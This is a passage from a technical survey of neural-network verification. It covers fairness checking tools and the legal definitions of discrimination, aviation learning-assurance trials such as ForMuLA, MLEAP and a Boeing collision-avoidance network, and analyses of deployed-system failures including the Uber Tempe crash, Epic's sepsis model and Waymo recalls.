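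*FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) checks the same property by calculating with intervals instead of using a constraint solver, which lets it analyse networks with up to 10,000 hidden neurons. It divides the inputs further only where it has not yet reached an answer, and reports the share of possible inputs it has proved fair. It found violations in all 32 networks tested, and certified between 19% and 99.8% of the inputs. The number of input features seems to matter more than the number of neurons. FairQuant settled every case for the 10,000-neuron network, which has six input features, in 101 seconds, but left 81% of cases undecided for a network with 128 hidden neurons and 13 input features.

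These percentages count combinations of attributes, not people. One of the credit datasets describes 1,000 people, but a network trained on it accepts over 435 trillion combinations, and FairQuant weights them all equally by default. A network certified on 98% of combinations could still treat many real applicants unfairly if their attributes fell in the other 2%.

Finding a violation doesn't make a network fairer, as *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) points out, so some researchers now build fairness into training or repair. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest such tool, PROF. Given a trained network and a list of people, PROF adjusts the network until it can prove that changing those people's protected attributes would not change the decision. The guarantee covers only the people on the list, but across the full datasets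 PROF improved measured fairness by about 96% on average, compared with 71% for the best earlier method.

### Proxies for a protected attribute

A developer can pass a check for this form of individual fairness by removing the protected attribute from the network's inputs, because changing the attribute then cannot change the output.

Suppose a bank refuses everyone from certain postcodes and approves everyone else. If 80% of one ethnic group and 20% of another live in those postcodes, the bank approves 20% of the first group and 80% of the second. Changing an applicant's recorded ethnicity would never change the decision, so a proof of individual fairness would be correct, but it would not cover the effect of postcode.

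Albarghouthi and colleagues found this effect in their own tests. None of their decision trees used a person's sex, but FairSquare proved several unfair to women because they used attributes correlated with sex. In a smaller example, a hiring program considered only experience and the rank of an applicant's college. It failed the test because members of a minority tended to have attended lower-ranked colleges. It passed once the researchers gave experience five times as much weight.

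Engineers who suspect that a particular attribute is a proxy can write a stricter property. Fairify can check that two people of different races get the same decision even if their marital status also differs, and an engineer could do the same for postcode. But a network that satisfied this property could not use postcode even where it was relevant, and other attributes might together reveal much the same information.

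Bias can also enter through the training labels, for instance if past loan officers judged one group more harshly. In *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues observe that few verification frameworks can prove useful properties of the data. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) tests how changes to possibly biased labels would affect the network's prediction for one person at a time.

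Correcting a difference between groups can violate individual fairness. Albarghouthi and colleagues repaired one decision tree by giving women a 15% chance of having a low-salary decision reversed. FairSquare then proved the tree fair under all three population models, and the tree's accuracy fell only from 79% to 76%. But a man and a woman with identical records had different chances of a high salary. In the US, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 also forbids employers to adjust employment test scores by sex or race.

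### Why the definitions conflict

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, the tool rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that its high-risk ratings were equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings are compatible, and that the equal reliability largely explains the disparity ProPublica found.

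The argument uses four quantities for each group:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend whom the tool rates high-risk.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people who reoffend whom the tool rates low-risk.

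In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly rates pN(1 − FNR) of them high-risk. For every correct high-risk rating there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong ratings by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Suppose two groups have the same PPV of 0.6 and the same FNR of 0.35, but base rates of 0.5 and 0.4. Their false positive rates must then be

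1 × 0.667 × 0.65 ≈ 0.43 and 0.667 × 0.667 × 0.65 ≈ 0.29.

A developer could lower the first group's rate to 0.29 and keep the PPV at 0.6, but that group's FNR would rise to 0.57. The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or every high-risk rating is right. Otherwise no model can equalise all three quantities, so a verifier that required all three to be equal would fail every imperfect model. Calibration, which compares people with the same score, is a slightly different condition from equal PPV. Chouldechova notes that Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar conflict for it.

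The COMPAS data covered 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida. 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended within two years. If the positive predictive value and false negative rate were equal for both groups, these base rates would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was higher because COMPAS missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who reoffended. The base rates depend on which offences the authorities recorded, so they may reflect unequal policing.

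Which inequality matters most depends on what people do with the rating. If a high-risk rating adds 12 months to a sentence, false positive rates of 0.43 and 0.29 mean that people in the first group who would not have reoffended serve about 1.7 months more on average than their counterparts in the second. If the rating instead gives someone access to support, a false positive may do little harm. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

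### The four-fifths rule in the United States

US employment law has a numerical threshold, the four-fifths rule, which four federal agencies included in guidelines published in 1978. Under this rule, regulators generally see evidence of adverse impact if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's. FairSquare bounds the same ratio, but with a limit of 0.85 instead of 0.80.

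The four-fifths rule is only a rough guide, and it ignores sample size. If an employer hires 50% of men and 42% of women, the ratio is 0.84 and the employer passes. With 100 applicants of each sex, a gap this size could easily be chance. With 10,000 of each, it almost certainly is not, but the ratio is the same. An employer who hires three of six men and two of six women fails, although hiring one more woman would make the rates equal. The guidelines therefore let regulators consider statistical significance as well.

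The rule's result also depends on whether people count approvals or refusals. If a bank approves 99% of one group and 95% of another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.96, but the second group is five times as likely to be refused. An employer who fails the test can still argue that the job requires the selection method, and no verifier can settle that argument by analysing the model.

Federal agencies are abandoning cases based on disparate impact, where a practice harms one group more than another without proof of intent. The Education Department will treat unequal effects of school policies as discrimination only if they are intentional, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission followed in August, arguing that such cases exceed its authority and in effect make companies base decisions on race, according to Law360's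 *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

The EEOC, the employment regulator, has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines on avoiding inadvertent discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These are probably the 1978 guidelines. The EEOC has also voted to propose ending employers' duty to report the make-up of their workforce, according to Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*. Ending that duty would leave outsiders with less data for measuring disparities.

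Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, so withdrawing the guidelines would not by itself stop workers from suing. But the agency responsible for the four-fifths rule could stop endorsing it after a developer had designed a fairness check around it, even though neither the model nor its effects had changed.

### Why EU law resists automation

EU law distinguishes direct discrimination, which means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute, from indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. A proof of individual fairness is mainly relevant to direct discrimination, and measures that compare groups are mainly relevant to indirect discrimination. A court may still accept a disparity between groups if the rule serves a legitimate aim by proportionate means. The AI Act's duty to examine data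 for bias depends on these laws, because the duty covers discrimination that other EU laws prohibit.

In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue that no fixed metric can capture fairness. In each case, judges decide whom the rule affects, which groups to compare, whether the harm is serious enough and what evidence to admit. The law sets no general threshold for an illegal disparity, and judges' decisions vary between countries. Wachter and colleagues consider this flexibility intentional and valuable. If developers fixed these decisions in code, they would be making political choices that belong to courts and legislators.

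They also warn that this flexibility lets companies choose whichever metric makes their systems look best. People may never learn that an algorithm has disadvantaged them, and judges cannot rely on intuition to recognise patterns that look nothing like human prejudice.

Even the statistical tests that courts use can mislead. Judges have sometimes asked whether the protected group makes up most of the people a rule harms. Wachter and colleagues imagine a company with 100 white and 10 Black employees, whose new rule harms all 10 Black employees. Under this test, the company could escape a finding of discrimination by also harming just 10 of the white employees.

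### Metrics as evidence for courts

Wachter and colleagues propose that developers routinely produce statistics for judges to interpret. Their preferred measure, conditional demographic disparity, compares a protected group's share of the people who lose out with its share of the people who benefit, among people who are similar in some relevant respect.

They illustrate it with graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, so the women's rate was just below four-fifths of the men's. The table shows admission rates for six departments, calculated from the figures that Wachter and colleagues reproduce.

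| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| A | 62% of 825 | 82% of 108 |
| B | 60% of 520 | 68% of 25 |
| C | 37% of 325 | 34% of 593 |
| D | 33% of 417 | 35% of 375 |
| E | 28% of 191 | 24% of 393 |
| F | 6% of 373 | 7% of 341 |
| All six | 44% of 2,651 | 30% of 1,835 |

Women were admitted at a higher rate than men in four of the six departments, but they applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Across the six, women made up 46% of those rejected and 32% of those admitted. Adjusting for department changes these shares to 40% of those rejected and 42% of those admitted.

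Adjusting for department answers the charge that admissions staff favoured men. It doesn't explain why the departments that women chose had so few places, which someone might also consider unfair. The choice of factor can decide the result. A bank that adjusted for postcode might make a racial disparity disappear from its figures, even if the disparity arose through postcode. Wachter and colleagues leave the courts to choose the factors and to decide how much disparity is too much. They also warn against searching through every possible factor, because some groups will show a disparity by chance.

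*Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) compares well-known cases of algorithmic unfairness with EU case law. It finds that lawyers as well as computer scientists often leave their assumptions about equality unstated. On this view, the metrics are not the only cause of the mismatch, and a formula can help a court by making an assumption explicit.

Other researchers have worked on making the statistics more reliable. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) calculates confidence intervals for disparities and flags groups whose disadvantage exceeds a stated tolerance. This deals with the sample-size problem in the four-fifths rule, but someone must still set the tolerance. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) is about audits that stay valid when the population changes.

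An audit also has to describe the model that people face. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers a company that passes an audit and then deploys a different model. The auditor has seen the original model's decisions on only a limited set of people, so the new model could make the same decisions about them and be much less fair to everyone else.

### What lay people consider fair

If courts and legislators have to choose between definitions, they might want to know which one the public prefers. Experiments have given different answers.

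Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, asked online workers which of two algorithms was more discriminatory. In scenarios about criminal risk and skin cancer, demographic parity best matched the choices of most participants, even after the researchers had explained the alternatives. Chouldechova considers this definition hard to justify for predicting reoffending, because it ignores who reoffends.

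Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, asked online workers how to divide a loan between two applicants with different repayment rates. People tended to prefer dividing it in proportion to those rates over splitting it equally or giving it all to the applicant with the higher rate. Support for giving that applicant the whole loan was higher when the applicant was Black.

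Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020) tested a more direct conflict in *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning Models*. They showed 502 online workers pairs of models for bail decisions. Each model equalised one property across racial groups while sacrificing another. Participants tended to prefer equal false positive rates to equal accuracy, but for every trade-off tested, a substantial minority strongly preferred the other option.

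Participants in the three experiments answered different questions about different decisions, so the results do not strictly contradict each other. The participants were online workers, who are not a representative sample of the public, and they judged hypothetical cases that did not affect them. A defendant or a refused borrower might answer differently. In the bail experiment, even when most participants considered a model fair and unbiased, they did not agree that it was preferable to a human judge.

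## Trials of verification tools against aviation requirements

The people who build verifiers choose most of the problems in the competitions. EASA has worked with companies to try verification methods against its own learning-assurance objectives, using components intended for aviation. According to EASA, its first study with Daedalean, in 2020, examined whether existing guidance could apply to neural networks. A second study developed the idea of learning assurance further, and two later projects, ForMuLA and MLEAP, tested methods in practice.

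### Estimating the life of a bearing

EASA and Collins Aerospace published Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA) in April 2023. They tried formal methods on a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in an aircraft will last. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, so an error would not directly affect the aircraft's controls.

EASA and Collins concluded that formal methods can help assess stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour, all of which EASA's objectives cover. They relied partly on statistical methods to check data quality.

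Collins had already supplied three versions of the network to the VNN-COMP competition in 2022. Ladner and colleagues describe the properties that tools must check. Robustness requires the estimate to stay close to the original when between 2 and 16 input values change by 5% to 40%. Monotonicity requires the estimate to respond in the expected direction when inputs shift in one direction by 5% to 20%. For example, stronger vibration should not lengthen a bearing's estimated life. "If-then" properties require the estimate to fall in an expected range whenever the inputs fall in given ranges.

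A network that always output "400 hours" would be perfectly robust, and its estimate would never rise when vibration increased. Only the if-then properties could show that it was wrong, and they need someone who knows bearings well enough to choose sensible ranges. *Benchmark* (Kirov and Rollini, 2024) describes stability and monotonicity as non-functional requirements, meaning that they do not define the network's job.

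The requirements apply to every input the network might receive, but proving them for all inputs was too difficult. In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024) instead checked local properties around the points in a test dataset. They combined abstract interpretation, which can prove a property, with simulations that search for counterexamples. They left for future work the question of how well the local properties approximate the global ones. The proofs cover more than the individual test points, but they still depend on a good choice of test data. If a bearing wears in a way that the test data do not include, its measurements may lie outside every region they checked.

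EASA and Collins acknowledged that the tools need further development before engineers can use them widely, especially on models with many inputs. Collins had an interest in a favourable result. The project's goals included proposing formal methods as a way to meet certification objectives and positioning Collins as a "tech leader" (Cofer, 2023, *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*).

### Three aviation tasks

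MLEAP, the Machine Learning Application Approval project, covered more methods and harder tasks. EASA wanted it to identify ways to guarantee that data are complete and representative, and that models are robust and generalise to new data. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out the project and published their final report in May 2024. The report gives their opinion, not EASA's. Numalis sells a verifier based on abstract interpretation, so it had a commercial interest in how the project rated formal methods.

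Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues, in *MLEAP Final Report*, set a target for each task:

- A speech recogniser should transcribe air traffic controllers' instructions with a word error rate of at most 10%, whatever the noise, accent or speed of speech.
- An image model should detect damage to aircraft, such as dents and lightning strikes, with 95% accuracy.
- A collision-avoidance network should reproduce the ACAS Xu lookup tables completely.

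The first two targets allow errors that could matter a great deal. If each word had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, a ten-word instruction would be fully correct only about 35% of the time. A mistake in an altitude may do harm, unlike one in a greeting. Belkacem and colleagues similarly argue that the value of 95% accuracy depends on where the 5% of errors fall and whether the rest of the system can handle them. They found a large gap between standard technical scores and what industry needs to know.

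The collision-avoidance target is much clearer because the tables define the correct answer for each entry. But a network that reproduced them perfectly would also reproduce any mistakes in them.

### Are the data complete?

Belkacem and colleagues identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether a dataset is complete and representative. They then tested existing methods on tables of numbers, images and speech. No method could isolate even some of these factors, so experts had to interpret every result. The methods gave useful information about tables and images, but not about speech.

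To measure completeness objectively, engineers would need to know everything that can happen in service and how often it happens. Completeness can also conflict with representativeness. If one inspection photograph in 1,000 shows lightning damage, a representative set of 10,000 would contain about ten examples, probably too few to train or test a model on. Engineers can add more examples, but the damage would then be more common in the set than in real inspections.

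This weakens the evidence from held-out tests too, because the project found no tool that could confirm that test data represent service conditions.

The more recent *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* provides a table format for defining an operational design domain, which helps engineers state what the data should cover. The paper applies the format to pyCASX, a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks, and the resulting definition is more detailed than earlier ones for the same task. Engineers can compare a dataset with such a definition, but they still have to judge whether the definition leaves anything out.

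### Bounds on generalisation

A generalisation bound limits how much worse a model can perform on new data than on its training data. One textbook bound assumes that the training examples are independent and come from the same source as future inputs. With 95% confidence,

gap ≤ √((b × ln 2 + ln 20) / (2n)).

The gap is the error rate on new data minus the error rate on the training data, b is the number of bits needed to store the model's weights, and n is the number of training examples.

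For a model with 1,000 8-bit weights that learns from a million examples, the bound is about 5 percentage points, which could be useful. For a model with a million such weights and the same data, it is about 167 percentage points, which gives no information because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

Belkacem and colleagues similarly found that the several bounds they tested could be precise for networks of moderate size but were inconclusive for deep ones. Models that generalised worse scored better on some of the measures that researchers use to predict generalisation.

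This is less of a problem when engineers have independent test data, because the 3/n rule for tests with no failures does not depend on model size. Belkacem and colleagues recommend supplementing the bounds with statistical tests, simulation and conformal prediction.

Collins has since worked on a bound that doesn't rely on statistics. Clavière, in *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods*, presents a method that gives a mathematical guarantee instead of a confidence level. The simplest guarantee of this general type works by covering the input space with test points. Suppose that every possible input lies within a distance r of a test point, and that the network's error at each test point is at most e. If the network's output changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the correct answer by at most M, then

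error at any input ≤ e + (L + M) × r.

If a bearing-life estimator has e = 10 hours, L = M = 2 hours per unit, and r = 5 units, its estimate is never wrong by more than 30 hours. A verifier can help calculate L, but engineers need knowledge of bearings to justify M. They also need enough test points. Testing ten values for each of five inputs takes 100,000 combinations, which is feasible. Doing the same for the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image is not, because it would take 10³⁰⁷² combinations.

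### Which method suits which property

Belkacem and colleagues compared empirical, statistical and formal methods. Empirical methods include field trials and having experts judge a system's outputs. Statistical methods calculate measures on test data. Formal methods include the verifiers described earlier. The table restates Belkacem and colleagues' ratings.

| What engineers want to assess | Empirical methods | Statistical methods | Formal methods |
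|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of the training algorithm | Unsuitable | Suitable | Unsuitable, as the algorithm is probably too large |
| Stability of the trained model | Possible, with limited confidence | Suitable | Suitable |
| Stability of the model once converted for the aircraft's computer | Possible, with limited confidence | Suitable | Suitable |
| Bias, or systematic error | Poorly suited | Suitable | Poorly suited |
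| Variance, or sensitivity to the choice of training data | Poorly suited | Suitable | Poorly suited |
| Robustness in corner cases | Only for very specific catastrophic scenarios | Suitable | Possible alongside statistical methods |
| Relevance, or which parts of an input affect the output | Requires expert judgement | Unsuitable | Suitable alongside empirical methods |
| Reachability, or which states a system can get into | Unsuitable | Unsuitable | Suitable |
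| Large models | Requires people's time | Possible through sampling | Possible, but only locally |

Belkacem and colleagues call these ratings an "a priori" assessment, so they are expert judgements rather than experimental results. But the project's experiments led them to recommend combining methods. They found that tools can mostly verify only local stability and robustness, except on some models with few inputs. A "suitable" rating for formal methods therefore usually means that engineers can prove stability around chosen inputs, not throughout the operational design domain.

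In 2025, Szász et al. and Manino et al. reported rounding problems that make the rating for converted models look too favourable.

The table does not rate how well any method checks whether a component does its intended job, treats people fairly or lets a pilot override it. A developer could find a suitable method for every property in the table and still lack evidence that the component meets these requirements.

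### A Boeing collision-avoidance network

Cofer also describes an analysis of a Boeing network that plans how to avoid another aircraft. The network had already flown in a controlled test with two light aircraft. It learned by trial and error in a simulator, with a penalty for coming within 2,000 metres of the other aircraft and a reward for returning to its route. Unlike the ACAS Xu networks, it had no lookup table to copy, so the engineers had to write down what they expected it to do.

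The network receives eight numbers, including the distance to the other aircraft and its relative heading. It returns a turn of up to 3 degrees per second to the left or right. The engineers used the constraint solver Marabou to find out whether the network would let the distance shrink when the aircraft were exactly 2,000 metres apart. The distance changes at the rate

v_other × cos α − v_own × cos φ.

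Here v_other and v_own are the speeds of the other aircraft and one's own. α is the angle between the other aircraft's course and the line from one's own aircraft to it, and φ is the angle between one's own course and the same line. The first term is how fast the other aircraft moves away along the line, and the second is how fast one's own aircraft moves along it towards the other aircraft.

Suppose both aircraft fly at the same speed and the other aircraft is on the right, with a heading 2 degrees further to the right. The distance between them grows if the network turns its aircraft right by less than 2 degrees, but shrinks if it turns right by 3 degrees. The engineers could therefore replace the formula with the rule that the turn must be smaller than the difference in heading. Because this rule is linear, Marabou can check it.

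The engineers sampled directions to the other aircraft from 0 to 180 degrees and found violations in every direction they tried. They thought the simulator had rarely produced these situations, so the network had probably received too little training on them.

The violations are fairly mild, although they breach the network's main safety requirement, which was to keep the aircraft 2,000 metres apart. The network can turn its aircraft by at most 3 degrees in a second, so its output affects the result only if the two headings differ by less than 3 degrees. In the example above, if both aircraft fly at 60 metres per second and the other is directly to the right, the distance between them shrinks by only about 1 metre per second.

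The engineers also wrote expectations for six types of encounter, such as a head-on approach or being overtaken. Marabou found outputs that contradicted these expectations in five of the six. Cofer reports that the network always turned away from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction, but could fail to turn away from an incoming one at the minimum distance. In a separate robustness check, a small change to the inputs turned a strong left turn into a right turn, which could make an aircraft swing back and forth.

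The flight test alone could have revealed these problems only if the aircraft had happened to enter the same situations. Marabou could search whole ranges of situations, but it analysed single moments. It could not determine how often the dangerous situations occur in flight or whether the aircraft could reach all of them. Engineers could use realistic simulations to estimate how often they arise and reachability analysis to rule out those that cannot occur.

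During the demonstration flights, another program predicted the paths of both aircraft and could switch to a backup planner if the network's plan looked unsafe. The team also tried this setup with a deliberately defective network. Such a program can catch a bad plan even if nobody anticipated the network's error, but it needs accurate information about the other aircraft and a safe backup plan.

### Where networks are easiest to verify

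Cofer concluded in 2023 that engineers could make progress first with networks that are either simple or not critical to safety. If a failure would have only minor consequences, testing the network against its requirements might be enough. Cofer thought that a network with a few well-defined sensor inputs could eventually support even the most critical functions. Engineers would need to justify the claim that it has no unintended behaviour, using formal methods, other mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing.

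For many of these simple tasks, engineers already have an alternative to a neural network, such as the lookup table for ACAS Xu. Learning is most useful for harder tasks, like recognising a runway in a camera image. Cofer considers the networks for these tasks the hardest to verify, because they are large and their requirements are difficult to state. The lack of a precise requirement would remain a problem even if verifiers became fast enough for much larger networks.

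### What has changed since the trials

Tools now support more kinds of network and property. In 2023, Marabou could not handle the activation function at the end of the Boeing network, so the engineers removed it and adjusted the property to compensate. They also had to hold one angle constant in each analysis because the inputs were related by a sine, and Marabou accepted only linear relations. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN now supports that activation function and trigonometric functions. A new version of the standard file format, VNN-LIB 2.0, can express nonlinear relations and properties that involve several networks. Developers could handle most of the 2026 benchmarks written in it, but some tools still reverted to the old version for features they did not support.

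These changes make properties like the one for the Boeing network easier to state and check. They do not solve the data problems that MLEAP reported in 2024, because a verifier cannot detect which conditions are missing from a dataset.

MLEAP designed its recommended development process for models that learn from labelled examples before deployment. The Boeing network used reinforcement learning, so engineers who want approval for such a network cannot simply follow that process. EASA added reinforcement learning to its proposed guidance only in June 2026.

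In a 2026 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Paul, Prince and colleagues tried a different approach on an AI system that helps align an aircraft with a runway. They based their safety case on the Overarching Properties, which require developers to show that the written requirements capture what people want, that the system meets them, and that anything else in the system causes no unacceptable harm. A formal verifier can mainly help show that the system meets its written requirements.

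## Failures of deployed systems and monitoring in use

Trials before approval mostly find the problems engineers think to look for, but systems in service also fail in other ways. Some official reports on failures give enough detail to work out which requirement a system broke, whether anyone had written it down, and whether a tool could have checked it.

A deployed system can fail because its specification had a missing or wrong requirement, because the model did not meet its specification, or because the model did not work well with the rest of the system or with people. It can also fail because conditions differ from those the developers tested. Many failures have several of these causes.

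### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also explains why the car did not stop by itself.

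The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when it was more than 100 metres away. It was travelling at about 20 metres per second, and the automated system could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared. The car could therefore have stopped in

20² / (2 × 7) ≈ 29 metres,

plus the distance it covered while the braking built up. But the software kept changing its label for her between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was crossing the car's path. It never labelled her a pedestrian, because its designers had not considered people who cross away from a crosswalk.

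Uber's system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then delayed braking for one second. The company had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. By then the car could not avoid the collision, and the design did not allow hard braking just to make it less severe.

A proof that small pixel changes leave a label unchanged would not have covered the lost tracking history. A search in simulation could have found the problem only if engineers had included people crossing between crosswalks. Road testing had not revealed it, although Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. By the 3/n rule, 50,000 independent trips without such a crash would show only that such crashes happen on fewer than about one trip in 17,000.

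### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies software for hospital records, released a model to predict sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's area under the curve was 0.63. This measure is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, which combined three outside studies and obtained 0.65.

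*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier research in which Epic's sepsis prediction model caught 33% of sepsis cases at standard alert thresholds, and 12% of its alerts were correct. If 70 of 1,000 patients had sepsis, the model would catch about 23 of them and wrongly flag about 170 other patients. Epic replied that a higher threshold would reduce false alarms and suit doctors and nurses better, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. But a higher threshold would also miss more cases.

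The disagreement was partly about the specification. One of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which do not capture what matters to patients or hospitals (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests two further reasons for the poor results. The model used antibiotics as a predictor, although doctors who prescribe them often already suspect an infection. It may also have transferred badly to new hospitals, since Epic had built it on data from three health systems.

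Hospitals could have discovered this with existing tools by testing the model on their own patients, using a definition of sepsis that their doctors accepted. Wong and colleagues tested Epic's second version this way on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, each of which had first adjusted the model to its own past data. The scores rose to between 0.82 and 0.92, but the threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across the systems. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss many more cases or raise many more false alarms. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

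### Robotaxis and school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals, and to stay stopped. In autumn 2025, some Waymo robotaxis stopped for buses but then drove on too early. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, and which covers 3,067 vehicles.

Waymo's software was designed to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including buses. This did not cause cars to pass stopped school buses until an update changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software could then classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and drive the car on while the stop arm was still out. Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, and the company had corrected all the cars by 17 November. It knew of 12 citations linked to the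 fault and no collisions.

Engineers could have specified precisely that a car that has stopped for a bus must not move until the bus switches off its lights and retracts its arm, and a simulator can check this automatically. Repeating the same scenes after each update could have exposed the error, much as Bansal and colleagues' compatibility score exposes new mistakes in an updated model. A proof about the network that recognises buses would probably not have helped, because these cars had already stopped.

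A different error occurred after the correction, on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while students were boarding, according to a preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Tests of the software alone would not have caught the worker's mistake.

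In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether Waymo's correction was adequate. Most of the recorded incidents happened after Waymo said the correction was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March, as St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*.

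### Flooded roads and closed lanes

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected that the water might be impassable, but slowed down and drove on instead of stopping. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles with this fault.

As an interim measure, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads with a higher risk of flooding. This makes the danger less likely but does not improve how the cars handle floods.

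In November, Waymo issued two more recalls, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, after cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California had barred the cars from its freeways days earlier (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). A lane closure or a police officer can temporarily change what is legal on a road, so engineers cannot specify legal driving from permanent signs and maps alone.

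### Recalls of medical devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 AI devices cleared by the FDA and found 182 recalls, involving 60 of the devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the recalls, and 43% of all recalls came within a year of clearance.

Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall, after adjusting for factors such as manufacturer type and medical specialty. They did not adjust for whether a device included hardware, which may matter a great deal. Ren, Zheng and colleagues found in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that manufacturers had recalled 12% of devices that combined software with hardware and 2% of software-only devices.

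The causes are harder to establish. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, found that manufacturers attributed 42% of 162 recalls to software design and only 1% to user error, and were still investigating another 23%. But Ren and colleagues found that the most commonly reported problems with recalled devices concerned how people used them. Chen and colleagues used the manufacturer's explanation of each recall, while Ren and colleagues used all the problems reported for a device. "Software design" can also refer to the ordinary program around a trained model, so these figures do not show how many recalls a verifier could have prevented.

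### Classifying the failures

The table classifies the five failures for which official reports or published studies give enough detail.

| Failure | Requirement broken | Written down beforehand? | What could have checked it | Main kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Avoid people on the road | Not for people crossing between crosswalks | Simulation that included such crossings | Specification and integration |
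| Epic's first sepsis model | Identify sepsis early and reliably | Yes, but using billing codes | A statistical test on each hospital's patients | Specification and changed conditions |
| Waymo and school buses, autumn 2025 | Stay stopped for the bus | Yes, in state law | Simulation repeated after each update | Integration |
| Waymo and a school bus, January 2026 | Stay stopped for the bus | Yes, in state law | Trials that included the remote workers | Integration with people |
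| Waymo and flooding, April 2026 | Do not drive into impassable water | Unclear from the recall report | Simulation of flooded roads | Specification of the response |

A proof of local robustness would probably not have prevented any of these failures. The Uber software's unstable labelling comes closest to a component failure, but the car might still have stopped if the software had kept the woman's tracking history.

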